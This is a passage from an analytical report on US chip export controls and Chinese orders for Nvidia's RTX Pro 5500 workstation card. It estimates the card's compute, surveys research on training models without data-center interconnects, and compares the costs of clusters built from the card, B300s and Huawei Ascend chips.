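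Chinese companies' alternatives had changed. Two of Reuters' sources said that the companies had given up hoping Washington would allow them stronger chips, while computing capacity remained scarce. *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026) describes how they had also been renting advanced Nvidia chips in data centers abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted that too, in a November rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also introduced license requirements for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned operations. The October orders came before the rule, but the law firm notes that the industry had generally expected parts of it.

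### Which clause lets the card through

Nvidia's product page lists 21,760 CUDA cores (small arithmetic units), 84 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, according to Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*. The card can draw 600 watts. Here it is beside the RTX Pro 6000, the top card in the same series, and the RTX 5090:

| | RTX Pro 6000 | RTX Pro 5500 | RTX 5090 |
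|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA cores | 24,064 | 21,760 | 21,760 |
| Memory (GB) | 96 | 84 | 32 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,792 | 1,398 | 1,792 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 600 | 600 | 575 |
| TPP | 8,000 | unconfirmed | 6,704 |

Nvidia appears to have chosen the bandwidth deliberately. A narrower connection to the memory explains only part of the reduction from 1,792 GB/s. Nvidia's partner PNY lists a width of 416 bits, which Lilly suspects may be a misprint for 448. The RTX Pro 6000's memory would deliver 1,456 GB/s over 416 bits and 1,568 GB/s over 448, so in either case Nvidia must also have slowed the memory to get below 1,400. If the card has the RTX 5090's PCIe connection, which carries 128 GB/s, its memory and interconnect bandwidth add up to 1,526 GB/s, which is under the combined limit of 1,700.

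The TPP is harder to establish because it depends on how fast the card multiplies matrices, which can't be worked out from the core count alone. Nvidia advertises this speed in "AI TOPS", which its 2026 datasheet for the smaller RTX Pro 5000 defines as 4-bit operations with sparsity. The TPP is therefore twice the advertised number, as with the RTX 50 series. Nvidia rates the RTX Pro 6000 at 4,000 AI TOPS, which gives the TPP of 8,000 in the table. The RTX Pro 5000 has 14,080 cores and 2,142 AI TOPS, according to Wccftech, so its TPP is 4,284.

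Scaling those two cards to 21,760 cores gives a TPP of between 6,600 and 7,200 for the RTX Pro 5500, and the RTX 5090, with exactly that many cores, falls in this range. All of this assumes that Nvidia left the card's AI arithmetic alone. It didn't with the RTX 5090D, which kept every core of the RTX 5090 but has a TPP of only 4,750. The RTX Pro 5500 almost certainly uses the same 750-square-millimeter die, so there are three plausible cases:

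| | TPP | PD | For China, as a workstation card | For China, if designed or marketed for data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | about 6,700 | 8.9 | notification | license |
| Capped like the RTX 5090D | about 4,750 | 6.3 | none | license |
| Capped like the H20 | about 2,370 | 3.16 | none | none |

The public figures don't settle which case is right, but I would be surprised by the last.

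In that case the smaller RTX Pro 5000, which has 72 GB of memory and also stays under the bandwidth limit, would have nearly twice the TPP of the RTX Pro 5500, and Chinese companies would have little reason to order the 5500 by the million. Without a cap, Nvidia would have to notify BIS before shipping. The middle case best fits Nvidia's earlier cards and the reports that describe the card simply as export-compliant.

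In the first two cases, the card depends on the exemption for chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centers. ByteDance's use of the card doesn't affect the exemption, but Nvidia's conduct could. Bloomberg reports that Chinese companies tested the RTX 6000D with Nvidia's server suppliers. If Nvidia helped build servers around the newer card, BIS could argue that it was a data-center product.

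### What the orders add up to

Dividing by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives these totals:

| TPP per card | 1 million cards | 6 million cards |
|---|---|---|
| 6,700 | 420,000 H100s | 2.5 million H100s |
| 4,750 | 300,000 H100s | 1.8 million H100s |
| 2,370 | 150,000 H100s | 900,000 H100s |

These totals overstate what the cards could do as a training cluster, mainly because the cards have no NVLink. When eight cards with a TPP of 4,750 share one layer of the 70-billion-parameter model, the arithmetic takes 9.1 milliseconds and exchanging data over PCIe takes another 7.3. Eight H100s finish the layer in 3.7 milliseconds. In this layout, a million cards would do the work of about 230,000 H100s instead of 300,000. Removing the cap on the cards' arithmetic speed would raise that only to about 270,000, because the data exchanges would still take just as long.

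The card has two other advantages over gaming cards for training. Nvidia normally halves the speed of training arithmetic only on its gaming cards, so the RTX Pro 5500 may well run at full speed. If it doesn't, the 230,000 figure drops to about 145,000. Each card also has 84 GB of memory, so 14 cards can hold everything needed to train the 70-billion-parameter model, the same number as with H100s. That leaves plenty of room for long pipelines, which recover some of the time lost to slow links.

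Several competing companies will divide the cards among many sites, and the cards will arrive over a year or more, so the totals also don't describe a single machine. A million cards could draw 600 megawatts, compared with 210 megawatts for 300,000 H100s.

ByteDance and other companies have nevertheless found that they can train models by connecting large numbers of Nvidia's desktop chips, according to three people cited in Liu's *Nvidia’s Desktop Chips Become China’s Fallback for AI Training*. 정's account of that report describes early tests with the RTX Pro 5500 and limits the finding to pre-training (the long first stage of training, on large amounts of text) for small models. The tests were probably modest, since Nvidia had promised even early samples only for December. They make it plausible that the cards can train small models, as the arithmetic above also suggests, but they provide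 no evidence about a frontier model.

### Mainly for inference

The three companies plan to use the cards mainly for inference, according to all three of Reuters' sources. Inference suits the hardware better than training does, because a single card can hold a fairly large model.

The card has about a third of the H20's memory bandwidth, so a lone user of the 70-billion-parameter model would get 20 tokens per second from one card, compared with 57 from an H20. But if its TPP is 4,750, it has twice the H20's arithmetic speed. At that speed, it could process a 10,000-token prompt in 2.4 seconds instead of 4.7. With short texts and enough users, its maximum output would be about 4,200 tokens per second, compared with 2,100 for the H20. One card couldn't reach that maximum, because the model leaves only 14 GB of memory for the users' texts, but a group of cards sharing the model could come closer.

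A million RTX Pro 5500s have about the same total memory bandwidth as 420,000 H100s. The H20 order that worried the Institute for Progress in 2025, an estimated 1.33 million chips, matched the bandwidth of 1.6 million H100s. The bandwidth limit has therefore made Chinese inference considerably more expensive, particularly for long texts, though it hasn't stopped companies from ordering.

### Nvidia can't make enough

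Most of the cards on order don't exist yet, and Nvidia may never deliver many of them.

| Report (2026) | Chinese orders | Expected supply |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, October 20 | over 6 million | 5 to 10 percent of the quantities ordered; at most 3 million cards worldwide in 2027 |
| Bloomberg, early November | $70 billion, or about 6.4 million | tens of thousands, or roughly 1 percent, over the next few months |
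| The Information, December 2 | over 10 million | production of 6 million over one to two years |

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* gives the November figures, and 정 gives the December ones. The supply figures cover different periods, so they need not conflict. The 1 percent is a first delivery, and 6 million cards over two years would match the ceiling of 3 million a year. The 5 to 10 percent is harder to reconcile with these figures, but it may describe an early allocation, or Nvidia may plan to make far fewer cards than it could.

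At a TPP of 4,750 per card, 1 percent of the November orders is equivalent to about 19,000 H100s, less than a tenth of xAI's Colossus cluster. Five to 10 percent of 6 million cards is equivalent to 90,000 to 180,000 H100s. If a full year's production of 3 million cards all went to China, it would be equivalent to 900,000 H100s.

Reuters' sources said demand far exceeded Nvidia's planned production. Two of them expect that from 2027 Nvidia will use much of its capacity at the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC for Rubin, its next data-center platform. Commercial deliveries of the RTX Pro 5500 are due to begin in the first quarter of that year.

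The orders probably exaggerate demand as well. Buyers who expect to receive a tenth of what they order have a reason to order more than they need, and total orders rose from 6 million to 10 million in the six weeks after Nvidia's warning became public. November's restrictions on renting chips abroad may also explain some of the increase. Nvidia's production is a better guide than its orders to how much computing power China will gain.

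Beijing could reduce the number further. It isn't clear whether the regulator ever withdrew its 2025 instruction or would extend it to the RTX Pro 5500. The size of the orders suggests the buyers don't expect a ban, but the reported block on the RTX 5090D V2 in May 2026 shows they could be wrong. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have also decided to shift part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report that 정 cites.

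For now, China's chipmakers can't replace Nvidia. Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September 2026 that the company was limiting sales abroad because it could hardly meet demand at home. While that shortage lasts, a Chinese ban on the card would deprive the country's AI companies of computing power they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

### The argument in Washington

According to the headline on Stan's article, Nvidia blamed "outdated" curbs. The company has a point about efficiency. The TPP threshold of 4,800 dates from 2022, and Chinese companies are now paying $11,400 for a 600-watt card that, if capped, has less than a third of an H100's TPP.

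But someone who wants tighter controls could also call the rules outdated, because they rate each card separately, even in an order for 3 million. In November 2026, members of Congress called for investigations of Nvidia, new limits on chip exports and closer oversight of the Commerce Department's export policy (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's remote-access rule, the administration's main step that month, doesn't appear to affect below-threshold cards shipped directly to China, and it gives Chinese companies another reason to buy them. No US official seems to have commented publicly on the RTX Pro 5500 orders by early December, when Nvidia's first samples were due.

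## Experiments in training models without data-center links

DeepSeek and several academic groups have published results from clusters with little or no NVLink. The results show how far engineers can make up for slow links and limited memory, though most of the tests used small models or ran only briefly. ByteDance and the other companies that have tried training on Nvidia's desktop chips haven't published their results.

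### DeepSeek's cluster of PCIe cards

The largest of these clusters predates the export controls. DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the investment firm it grew out of, built it in 2021 to save money. An, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, describe about 10,000 A100s of the version that plugs into an ordinary PCIe slot, eight to a server. They compare the cluster with one made of Nvidia's own DGX A100 servers, in which NVLink connects all eight chips:

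| | DeepSeek's cluster | DGX A100 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit matrix multiplication per chip (trillion operations per second) | 220 | 263 |
| Network cards per server | 1 | 9 |
| Switches for 10,000 chips | 122 | 1,320 |
| Relative price of servers and network | 50 | 100 |
| Power per server (watts) | 2,500 | 4,200 |

The paper's main claim is 80 percent of the performance at half the cost. The performance figure seems to be based mainly on the matrix multiplication test, in which chips don't exchange data, so it provides little evidence about the effect of slow links.

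When DeepSeek trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 512 chips instead of 64, the time per step fell from 64.1 to 9.7 seconds. That is 82 percent of a perfect eightfold speedup, although the paper states 91 percent. At six operations per parameter per token, utilization was a respectable 51 percent or so on 64 chips and about 42 percent on 512. A 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model scaled less well. Doubling the cluster from 320 to 640 chips made each step only 1.6 times as fast.

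DeepSeek needed its own communication software to achieve this. It copies the gradients to the server's CPU, adds them up there and sends the total over the network while the GPUs continue computing. The software reached 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s between servers, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 GB/s for Nvidia's standard software on the same machines.

When DeepSeek turned to language models, it added some fast links to the cluster, using NVLink bridges that connect the cards in pairs. It had saved money on links before, but evidently thought that mixture-of-experts models needed better ones. For its next cluster, which it designed for those models, it planned one network card per GPU, the same ratio as in Nvidia's H100 servers.

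### Fitting a 34-billion-parameter model onto gaming cards

In *MEPipe*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters on 64 RTX 4090s. Each GPU had 24 GB of memory, and the eight servers that held them were connected by a 100 Gbps network. The largest model barely fits, so it is a good example of how engineers save memory.

At 16 bytes per parameter, the 34-billion-parameter model takes up 544 GB. Sun and colleagues split its layers across a pipeline of 16 cards, making four copies of the model on the 64 cards. Each card's share was 2.1 billion parameters, which would take 34 GB.

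Dividing the optimizer state among cards brings the memory needed per card below 24 GB. Of the 16 bytes, 12 are the optimizer state (the more precise copy and the two running averages), which a card needs only when it updates the parameters at the end of a step. In plain data parallelism, all four copies of the model would store the same optimizer state. Here each card keeps a quarter of it, updates that quarter of the parameters and sends the results to its three counterparts. This reduces the optimizer state from 25.5 to 6.4 GB per card and the total to 14.9 GB. Traffic stays about the same, because a card now needs the averaged gradients only for its own quarter.

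Temporary data takes up more of the memory, leaving about 5 GB for activations, the intermediate results a card stores in the forward pass and needs again in the backward pass. In an ordinary pipeline, the first card starts on many texts before the first correction comes back, so it must store the activations for all of them.

The usual remedy is recomputation. The card keeps only the input to each layer and repeats the rest of the forward pass when the correction arrives. According to Sun and colleagues, this saves 90 percent of the activation memory but requires 33 percent more computation.

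The researchers' software, MEPipe, avoids the extra computation by cutting each text into slices. A token's results depend only on earlier tokens, so the slices can go through the pipeline one after another while each card keeps what later slices need. The schedule also starts the backward pass earlier. The first card then stores activations for a number of slices instead of the same number of whole texts. With the 13-billion-parameter model, cutting texts into four slices reduced peak activation memory by more than 70 percent without adding traffic between cards.

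Slicing the texts also keeps the pipeline busier. The 13-billion-parameter model ran on a pipeline of eight cards, with 16 texts per copy in each step. Processing whole texts would leave the cards idle 30 percent of the time (7/23). Cutting each text into four slices makes 64 pieces and reduces the idle time to 10 percent (7/71). But very thin slices are inefficient because GPUs work best on large matrices.

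Sun and colleagues compared the gaming cards with half as many A100s:

| | 64 RTX 4090s | 32 A100s |
|---|---|---|
| Links within a server, both directions (GB/s) | 64 | 600 |
| Network per server (Gbps) | 100 | 800 |
| Seconds per step, 13 billion parameters | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Seconds per step, 34 billion parameters | 17.0 | 16.2 |
| Utilization, 13 billion parameters | 70% | 71% |
| Utilization, 34 billion parameters | 62% | 69% |

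The paper gives the RTX 4090s' best utilization as 35 percent, based on the card's peak of 330 trillion operations per second with 16-bit running sums. The researchers used 32-bit sums, for which the peak is 165 trillion, so the table uses that peak instead.

On this basis, the slow links barely reduced throughput with the 13-billion-parameter model and reduced it by perhaps a tenth with the larger one. An RTX 4090 had about half the throughput of an A100, mainly because it does arithmetic about half as fast. By the earlier calculation for a 70-billion-parameter model, tensor parallelism over PCIe would have limited the cards to at most about 53 percent utilization. Sun and colleagues ran only speed tests of 100 steps each and didn't train a model to completion.

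### A complete training run

In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on gaming GPUs. Training on 1.4 trillion tokens took 17.6 days, first on 24 RTX 5090s and then on 96. The model's benchmark results approach those of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. The team used pipeline and data parallelism, avoided tensor parallelism because the links between GPUs were slow, and did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers.

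Utilization fell from about 73 percent on 24 cards to about 59 percent on 96, so each card did 19 percent less work in the same time. The team had kept the batch the same size, so each card had less to compute per step, and averaging the gradients took a larger share of the time. The cluster used modified drivers that let the cards exchange data directly, and it would be slower with Nvidia's standard ones.

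A gaming card with high utilization on a small model can still be slower than a data-center chip with low utilization. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports only 21 percent utilization for pretraining on Nvidia's B300 data-center chips, but that is about 470 trillion operations per second per chip, twice the rate of an RTX 5090 in the 24-card cluster. The Puro-2B run took about 1.7 × 10²² operations in total, less than 1/300 of what the 70-billion-parameter example needs.

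### Using the server's memory

A card can train a much larger model if the server's ordinary memory holds most of the data. In *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) store the model there and send a few layers at a time to each of eight RTX 4090s in turn. The server also stores the inputs that the cards need to recompute a whole layer's activations, which is at least twice as fast as fetching the activations over PCIe.

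With this method, a single server could train all the parameters of a 32-billion-parameter model, using about 650 GB of ordinary memory. It could also fine-tune a 235-billion-parameter model by training only a small set of added parameters. The gaming cards reached at least 76 percent of the throughput that eight A800s achieved with existing software. This comparison somewhat overstates the gaming cards' relative performance, because RoundPipe was faster than the existing software on the A800s too, by up to 1.47 times.

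The RoundPipe tests are also the best evidence on long texts. The server could handle texts of 28,000 tokens with the 32-billion-parameter model and 73,000 tokens with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but the main speed comparisons used texts of only 2,048 tokens.

One of the models tested with RoundPipe was a mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion parameters. Each card loads whole layers, including all their experts, so tokens never have to travel to an expert on another card. That traffic took up much of DeepSeek's effort with V3. A layer of V3 has roughly 11.5 billion parameters, which take up 46 GB with their gradients. That is too much for an ordinary gaming card but might fit on an 84 GB workstation card, with the optimizer state kept in the server's memory. RoundPipe's experiments didn't include anything like this.

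Other work confirms that engineers can get around the memory limit. *PipeOffload* (Wan, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found that most standard pipeline setups can move at least half their activations off the GPU with negligible delay. *LLMQ* (2025), a program for training on one to four cards such as the RTX 4090, uses 8-bit arithmetic to train larger models about 50 percent faster.

Extra memory doesn't make a card compute faster. In *MegaTrain* (2026), a single RTX 3090 with 24 GB of memory trained a 14-billion-parameter model at 30 trillion operations per second. At that speed, training on a trillion tokens would take 88 years.

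### Synchronizing less often

Pipelines reduce the traffic within each copy of a model, but the copies still have to average their gradients at every step, which is what slowed the 96 RTX 5090s. Google DeepMind researchers developed a method called DiLoCo that lets the copies work independently for many steps.

Each group of chips starts with the same parameters, θ, and takes *H* ordinary training steps on its own share of the text without contacting the others. By then its parameters have moved to θₘ. The groups calculate their average movement,

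Δ = average of (θ − θₘ),

and use it to update the shared model, for example by θ_new = θ − αΔ. If α is 1, the new model is simply the average of the groups' models. DiLoCo's own version adds momentum, which means that earlier movements also influence the update. All groups then continue from the new model. The method reduces the number of exchanges by a factor of *H*, but the copies drift apart in the meantime, which could make the final model worse.

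So far, training on separate groups of chips appears to reduce model quality only slightly. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google paper, compared training on eight independent groups with ordinary training. Both methods produced models that performed about equally well. The tests covered dense models (which use all their parameters for every token) of up to 9 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models that use up to 3.8 billion per token. The groups needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. They exchanged one of 24 parts of the model at each step, so the network never carried the whole model at once, and they kept computing during the exchange. Google ran these tests on its own data-center chips.

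The largest run of this kind produced Covenant-72B, a dense model with 72 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Participants communicated over the ordinary internet and earned rewards for the computing power they contributed. Their computers took 30 training steps between exchanges and then sent only the largest changes.

With ordinary data parallelism, this model's 16-bit gradients would total 144 GB per step, or 4,320 GB over 30 steps. In the Covenant run, each participant sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This reduced each block of 4,096 values from 65,536 bits to 896, so the upload for the whole model was about 2 GB every 30 steps, about 2,200 times less than with ordinary data parallelism. Each participant's computer carried over most of what it left out to later rounds.

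At 40 percent utilization, eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips would compute for about 12 minutes between exchanges. Uploading 2 GB takes 16 seconds on a 1 Gbps line. Each participant must also download the files of every other participant whose work counts in that round, so downloads grow with the number of participants.

On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which presents the compression method, describes the run as roughly seven times the scale of the largest earlier one, which produced a 10-billion-parameter model called INTELLECT-1. Lidin and colleagues also list a 40-billion-parameter model, Consilience, but the version they tested scored no better than guessing on MMLU.

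Covenant-72B is still small compared with leading models. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's total. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open project, begun that September, that would need about five times Covenant-72B's computing.

Each participant in the 72-billion-parameter Covenant run was expected to have at least eight B200s, so only the links between participants were slow. The run also doesn't show that gaming cards can train a model that large. A participant with RTX 4090s would need at least 48 of them to hold a copy of the model, and those cards would have to exchange data constantly. A pipeline could probably handle that traffic, but none of these groups combined a long pipeline of gaming cards with infrequent synchronization.

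### How far the evidence goes

| Source | Chips in the model tests | Largest models | Extent of training | Longest text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | up to 640 A100s | 13 billion dense, 16 billion mixture-of-experts | speed tests | 4,096 |
| Sun and colleagues | 64 RTX 4090s | 34 billion dense | 100 steps | 4,096 |
| Luo, Cui and colleagues | 96 RTX 5090s | 2 billion dense | 1.4 trillion tokens | 4,096 |
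| Luo, Gao and colleagues | 8 RTX 4090s | 32 billion dense, 20 billion mixture-of-experts | speed tests | 73,000 |
| Lidin and colleagues | groups of 8 or more B200s | 72 billion dense | 1.1 trillion tokens | 2,048 |

In these experiments, the largest cluster of gaming cards had 96 cards, and the largest model fully pretrained on gaming cards had 2 billion parameters. No experiment in the table spread a mixture-of-experts model's experts across gaming cards, or used more than one server of gaming cards to train on long texts.

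Claims about thousands of gaming cards are extrapolations. Sun and colleagues used 64 cards to imitate a cluster of 2,048 by reducing the batch until each card had as little work per step as it would in the larger cluster. The pipeline was idle about 30 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, and each card did roughly a quarter less work in the same time. This is a useful test of the pipeline schedule, but it doesn't reproduce the network traffic or hardware failures of a real cluster that size.

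### Memory, links and failures

On a single card, memory is the main limit. *Quartet II* (2026) reports 92 percent utilization on one RTX 5090, but the model had only 1.1 billion parameters, the most that fit in the card's 32 GB in that test. A server's system memory can hold larger models, and the number of cards then limits the speed.

The Puro-2B run shows that links begin to matter more at around a hundred cards. The run lost a moderate amount of efficiency to averaging gradients, which creates the traffic that DiLoCo reduces most.

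With many thousands of cards, failures could become the biggest problem. Sun and colleagues estimate that a cluster of a thousand RTX 4090s would lose less than 5 percent of its time to them. They assume that the cards fail as often as A100s, about once every 12 hours across the cluster, and that recovery takes a few minutes. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 cards would have a failure every seven minutes and would get little done if each failure stopped all the cards.

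Independent groups also reduce this problem, because a failure stops only one group. The Google paper simulated failures among 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. Ordinary training did useful work 58 percent of the time, even when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. With eight independent groups, the figure was 88 percent. The researchers' real hardware, however, was on the order of a thousand chips.

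### What a limit on link speed could still do

Limiting link speed would do little to stop the training of dense models with up to a few tens of billions of parameters. The RTX 4090s in the MEPipe tests had about a tenth of the A100's link speed but lost little performance as a result, and Covenant-72B shows that the links between copies of a model can be even slower.

Large mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and the new Marin model, are the strongest remaining argument for a link limit. If their experts don't fit on one card, tokens have to cross between cards in nearly every layer, and synchronizing copies of the model less often doesn't reduce that traffic. By the earlier estimate, training DeepSeek-V3 without NVLink could have taken up to twice as long. That would be a substantial slowdown, but a developer could offset it with enough cheap cards or choose a model with fewer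 or smaller experts.

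## What a cluster of lesser chips would cost

A developer who makes up for slow links by buying more cards also has to pay for the servers that hold them, the network and the electricity. When the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) studied this approach in 2024, high-end gaming cards were cheap, and the main question was how many a Chinese buyer could get. By late 2026 the cards had become expensive, but Chinese companies were ordering similar ones by the million.

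### The 2024 forecast

IAPS simulated a "stockpiler", meaning Chinese actors who try to collect as many high-end gaming cards as they can. The simulation ran to 2035 in three versions:

| Scenario | How the stockpiler gets cards | How likely IAPS considered it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | legal imports, kept low enough not to provoke stricter controls | likely, if the controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly work and policy on gaming cards stays about the same |
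| Massive investment | very large legal imports, with broad access to the market | implausible, because BIS would probably react; an upper bound |
| Improved enforcement | fewer legal imports, plus smuggling | no estimate |

The forecast of up to millions of cards in ten years depended on price and market access. IAPS estimated that a high-end gaming card costs less than a tenth as much as a data-center chip and offers three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. It also assumed that the stockpiler might reach only part of the gaming market. Manufacturers shipped 11.6 million desktop graphics cards in the second quarter of 2025, according to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia GPU shipments jump 27 percent in Q2 2025*. At that rate, a million cards a year would be about 2 percent of sales, but the stockpiler wants the most powerful models, which are a small part of the total.

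IAPS estimated that data-center chips would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. It concluded that the stockpile would be enough to replicate OpenAI's GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much computing power as IAPS expected GPT-5 to use. The stockpile would not be enough to keep up with the leading developers. IAPS thought the decision to build the stockpile would depend mainly on how many AI chips China could make itself.

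### How the forecast has held up

Chinese companies bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards in about a year, according to Tom's Hardware. IAPS had allowed ten years for a stockpile of about that size, though the figures aren't quite comparable because IAPS left out workstation cards. It also expected very large legal imports to trigger countermeasures, but by early December 2026 the US government had announced none against the RTX Pro 5500. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered over 10 million of those cards, more than the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia had shipped worldwide through October 2025, a figure Epoch AI takes from Nvidia. The orders look more like the scenario IAPS called implausible than like its baseline, but deliveries may not, since Nvidia could reportedly fill only 1 percent of the orders at first.

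The price forecast has done worse. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* lists a case in which 10,000 H100s had a manufacturer's price of $250 million, or $25,000 each, and Epoch AI assumes about $40,000 for the B300, Nvidia's current data-center chip. The table compares what a buyer gets for a dollar, counting 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit running sums:

| | Trillion operations per second | Price | Billion operations per second per dollar |
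|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, US launch price | 165 | $1,599 | 103 |
| H100 | 989 | $25,000 | 40 |
| RTX 5090, US, October 2026 | 210 | $7,000 | 30 |
| B300, 2026 | 2,250 | $40,000 | 56 |

The RTX 4090 offered 2.6 times as much compute per dollar as the H100, or 5.2 times with 16-bit running sums, which is close to the range IAPS gave. The RTX 5090 now offers about half as much compute per dollar as the B300. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Secured 94% GPU Market Share In Q4 25* attributes the rise in card prices mainly to the memory shortage.

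The threefold speed gap was about right for the RTX 4090 and the H100. In the MEPipe tests, an RTX 4090 sustained 102 to 116 trillion operations per second, and an H100 at 40 percent utilization sustains about 400 trillion. But for the cards that Nvidia can sell in China without a license, the gap is widening faster than IAPS expected. The B300's peak is already 7.6 times that of a card with a TPP of 4,750, even if that card runs training arithmetic at full speed.

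This gap will keep growing as long as BIS leaves the threshold at 4,800, because data-center chips will improve and the permitted cards can't. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that 16-bit performance has doubled every 1.44 years. At that rate, data-center chips would become ten times as fast in less than five years.

IAPS also correctly expected Chinese AI chips to be about as powerful as high-end gaming cards. Huawei's Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, compared with 6,704 for the RTX 5090. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s by TPP. A million cards with a TPP of 4,750 would add about a third to that. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) cites an estimate that China's other chip designers together make half as many chips as Huawei. If those chips are included,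 the cards would add about 23 percent. That is close to IAPS's forecast of at most a fifth, although the forecast was for a whole stockpile and the 23 percent is for one year's purchases.

A million of these cards would add about a tenth to China's existing compute, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That total includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling has contributed more, around 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

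IAPS's conclusion about the frontier still seems right. By public estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. After losses from slow links, a million cards are equivalent to about 230,000 H100s. If all of them could train one model, they would match GPT-4's training in less than three days and Grok 4's in about two months. But several companies share the cards, and a company with a fifth of them would need over ten months to match Grok 4's training. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 output is equivalent to 23 million H100s, so American developers can add computing power much faster.

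### How many cards replace an H100

The number of lesser chips needed to match a cluster of better ones is

N₂ = N₁ × (P₁ × U₁) / (P₂ × U₂),

where N is the number of chips, P is the peak performance of each and U is utilization. The better chips have the subscript 1 and the lesser ones the subscript 2. At equal utilization, an H100 is worth 15,832 / 4,800 ≈ 3.3 chips rated just under the threshold.

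The cluster of 4,096 H100s trains the 70-billion-parameter model in about 45 days at 40 percent utilization. A company might instead buy RTX Pro 5500s. Each card's TPP is unconfirmed, but the figure that best fits Nvidia's earlier cards is 4,750, which corresponds to 297 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

| Utilization of the cards | Cards per H100 | Cards to replace 4,096 H100s |
|---|---|---|
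| 40% | 3.3 | 13,600 |
| 30% | 4.4 | 18,200 |
| 20% | 6.7 | 27,300 |

Thirty percent utilization is a reasonable middle value, because slow links reduce these cards' throughput by about a quarter relative to H100s when each layer is split over eight chips. Researchers have measured much higher utilization on gaming cards by using pipelines, but on no more than 96 cards at a time.

At the failure rate Meta recorded for its H100s, a cluster of about 19,000 cards would have a failure every 2.6 hours. If each failure wiped out ten minutes of work, the cluster would lose 6 percent of its time and need about 19,400 cards instead of 18,200.

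### The bill

Here is the same job on three kinds of hardware. The Ascend 950DT is the version of Huawei's current chip with the fastest memory, and Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for it. The RTX Pro 5500 costs $11,400, as Stan reported. (The list price is slightly higher. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) implies about $11,700.)

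| | RTX Pro 5500 | B300 | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 297 | 2,250 | 500 |
| Assumed utilization | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Chips needed, including failures | 19,400 | 1,810 | 11,200 |
| Chips ($ million) | 221 | 72 | 224 |
| Servers ($ million) | 97 | 18 | 56 |
| Network ($ million) | 49 | 9 | 56 |
| Electricity for four years ($ million) | 54 | 11 | 38 |
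| Total ($ million) | about 420 | about 110 | about 370 |

All the figures below the chip prices are based on round assumptions. Servers cost $5,000 per chip, or $10,000 for the B300. The network costs $2,500 per chip for the RTX Pro 5500 and $5,000 for the other two. Each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.0 kilowatt (RTX Pro 5500), 2.2 kilowatts (B300) or 1.2 kilowatts (Ascend), and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The Ascend power figure assumes the chip is as efficient as Huawei's previous generation, whose large systems do 2.5 times less work per watt than Nvidia's best Blackwell servers, according to IFP. The totals leave out buildings and staff. Including buildings would widen the cost gap between the RTX Pro 5500 and B300 clusters, because the RTX cards need about 19 megawatts and the B300s only 4.

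The workstation cards therefore cost almost four times as much as B300s for the same work. If the company kept each cluster busy for four years, a 45-day training run would cost about $13 million on the cards and $3.4 million on the B300s.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* calls the economics of combining hundreds of small chips to match an H100 "punishing". That is fair for phone or laptop chips, but replacing an H100 takes only four or five cards just under the threshold. The essay also notes that the largest decentralized training run reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model. But such runs connect computers over the internet, and a company with thousands of cards in one building has much better links between them.

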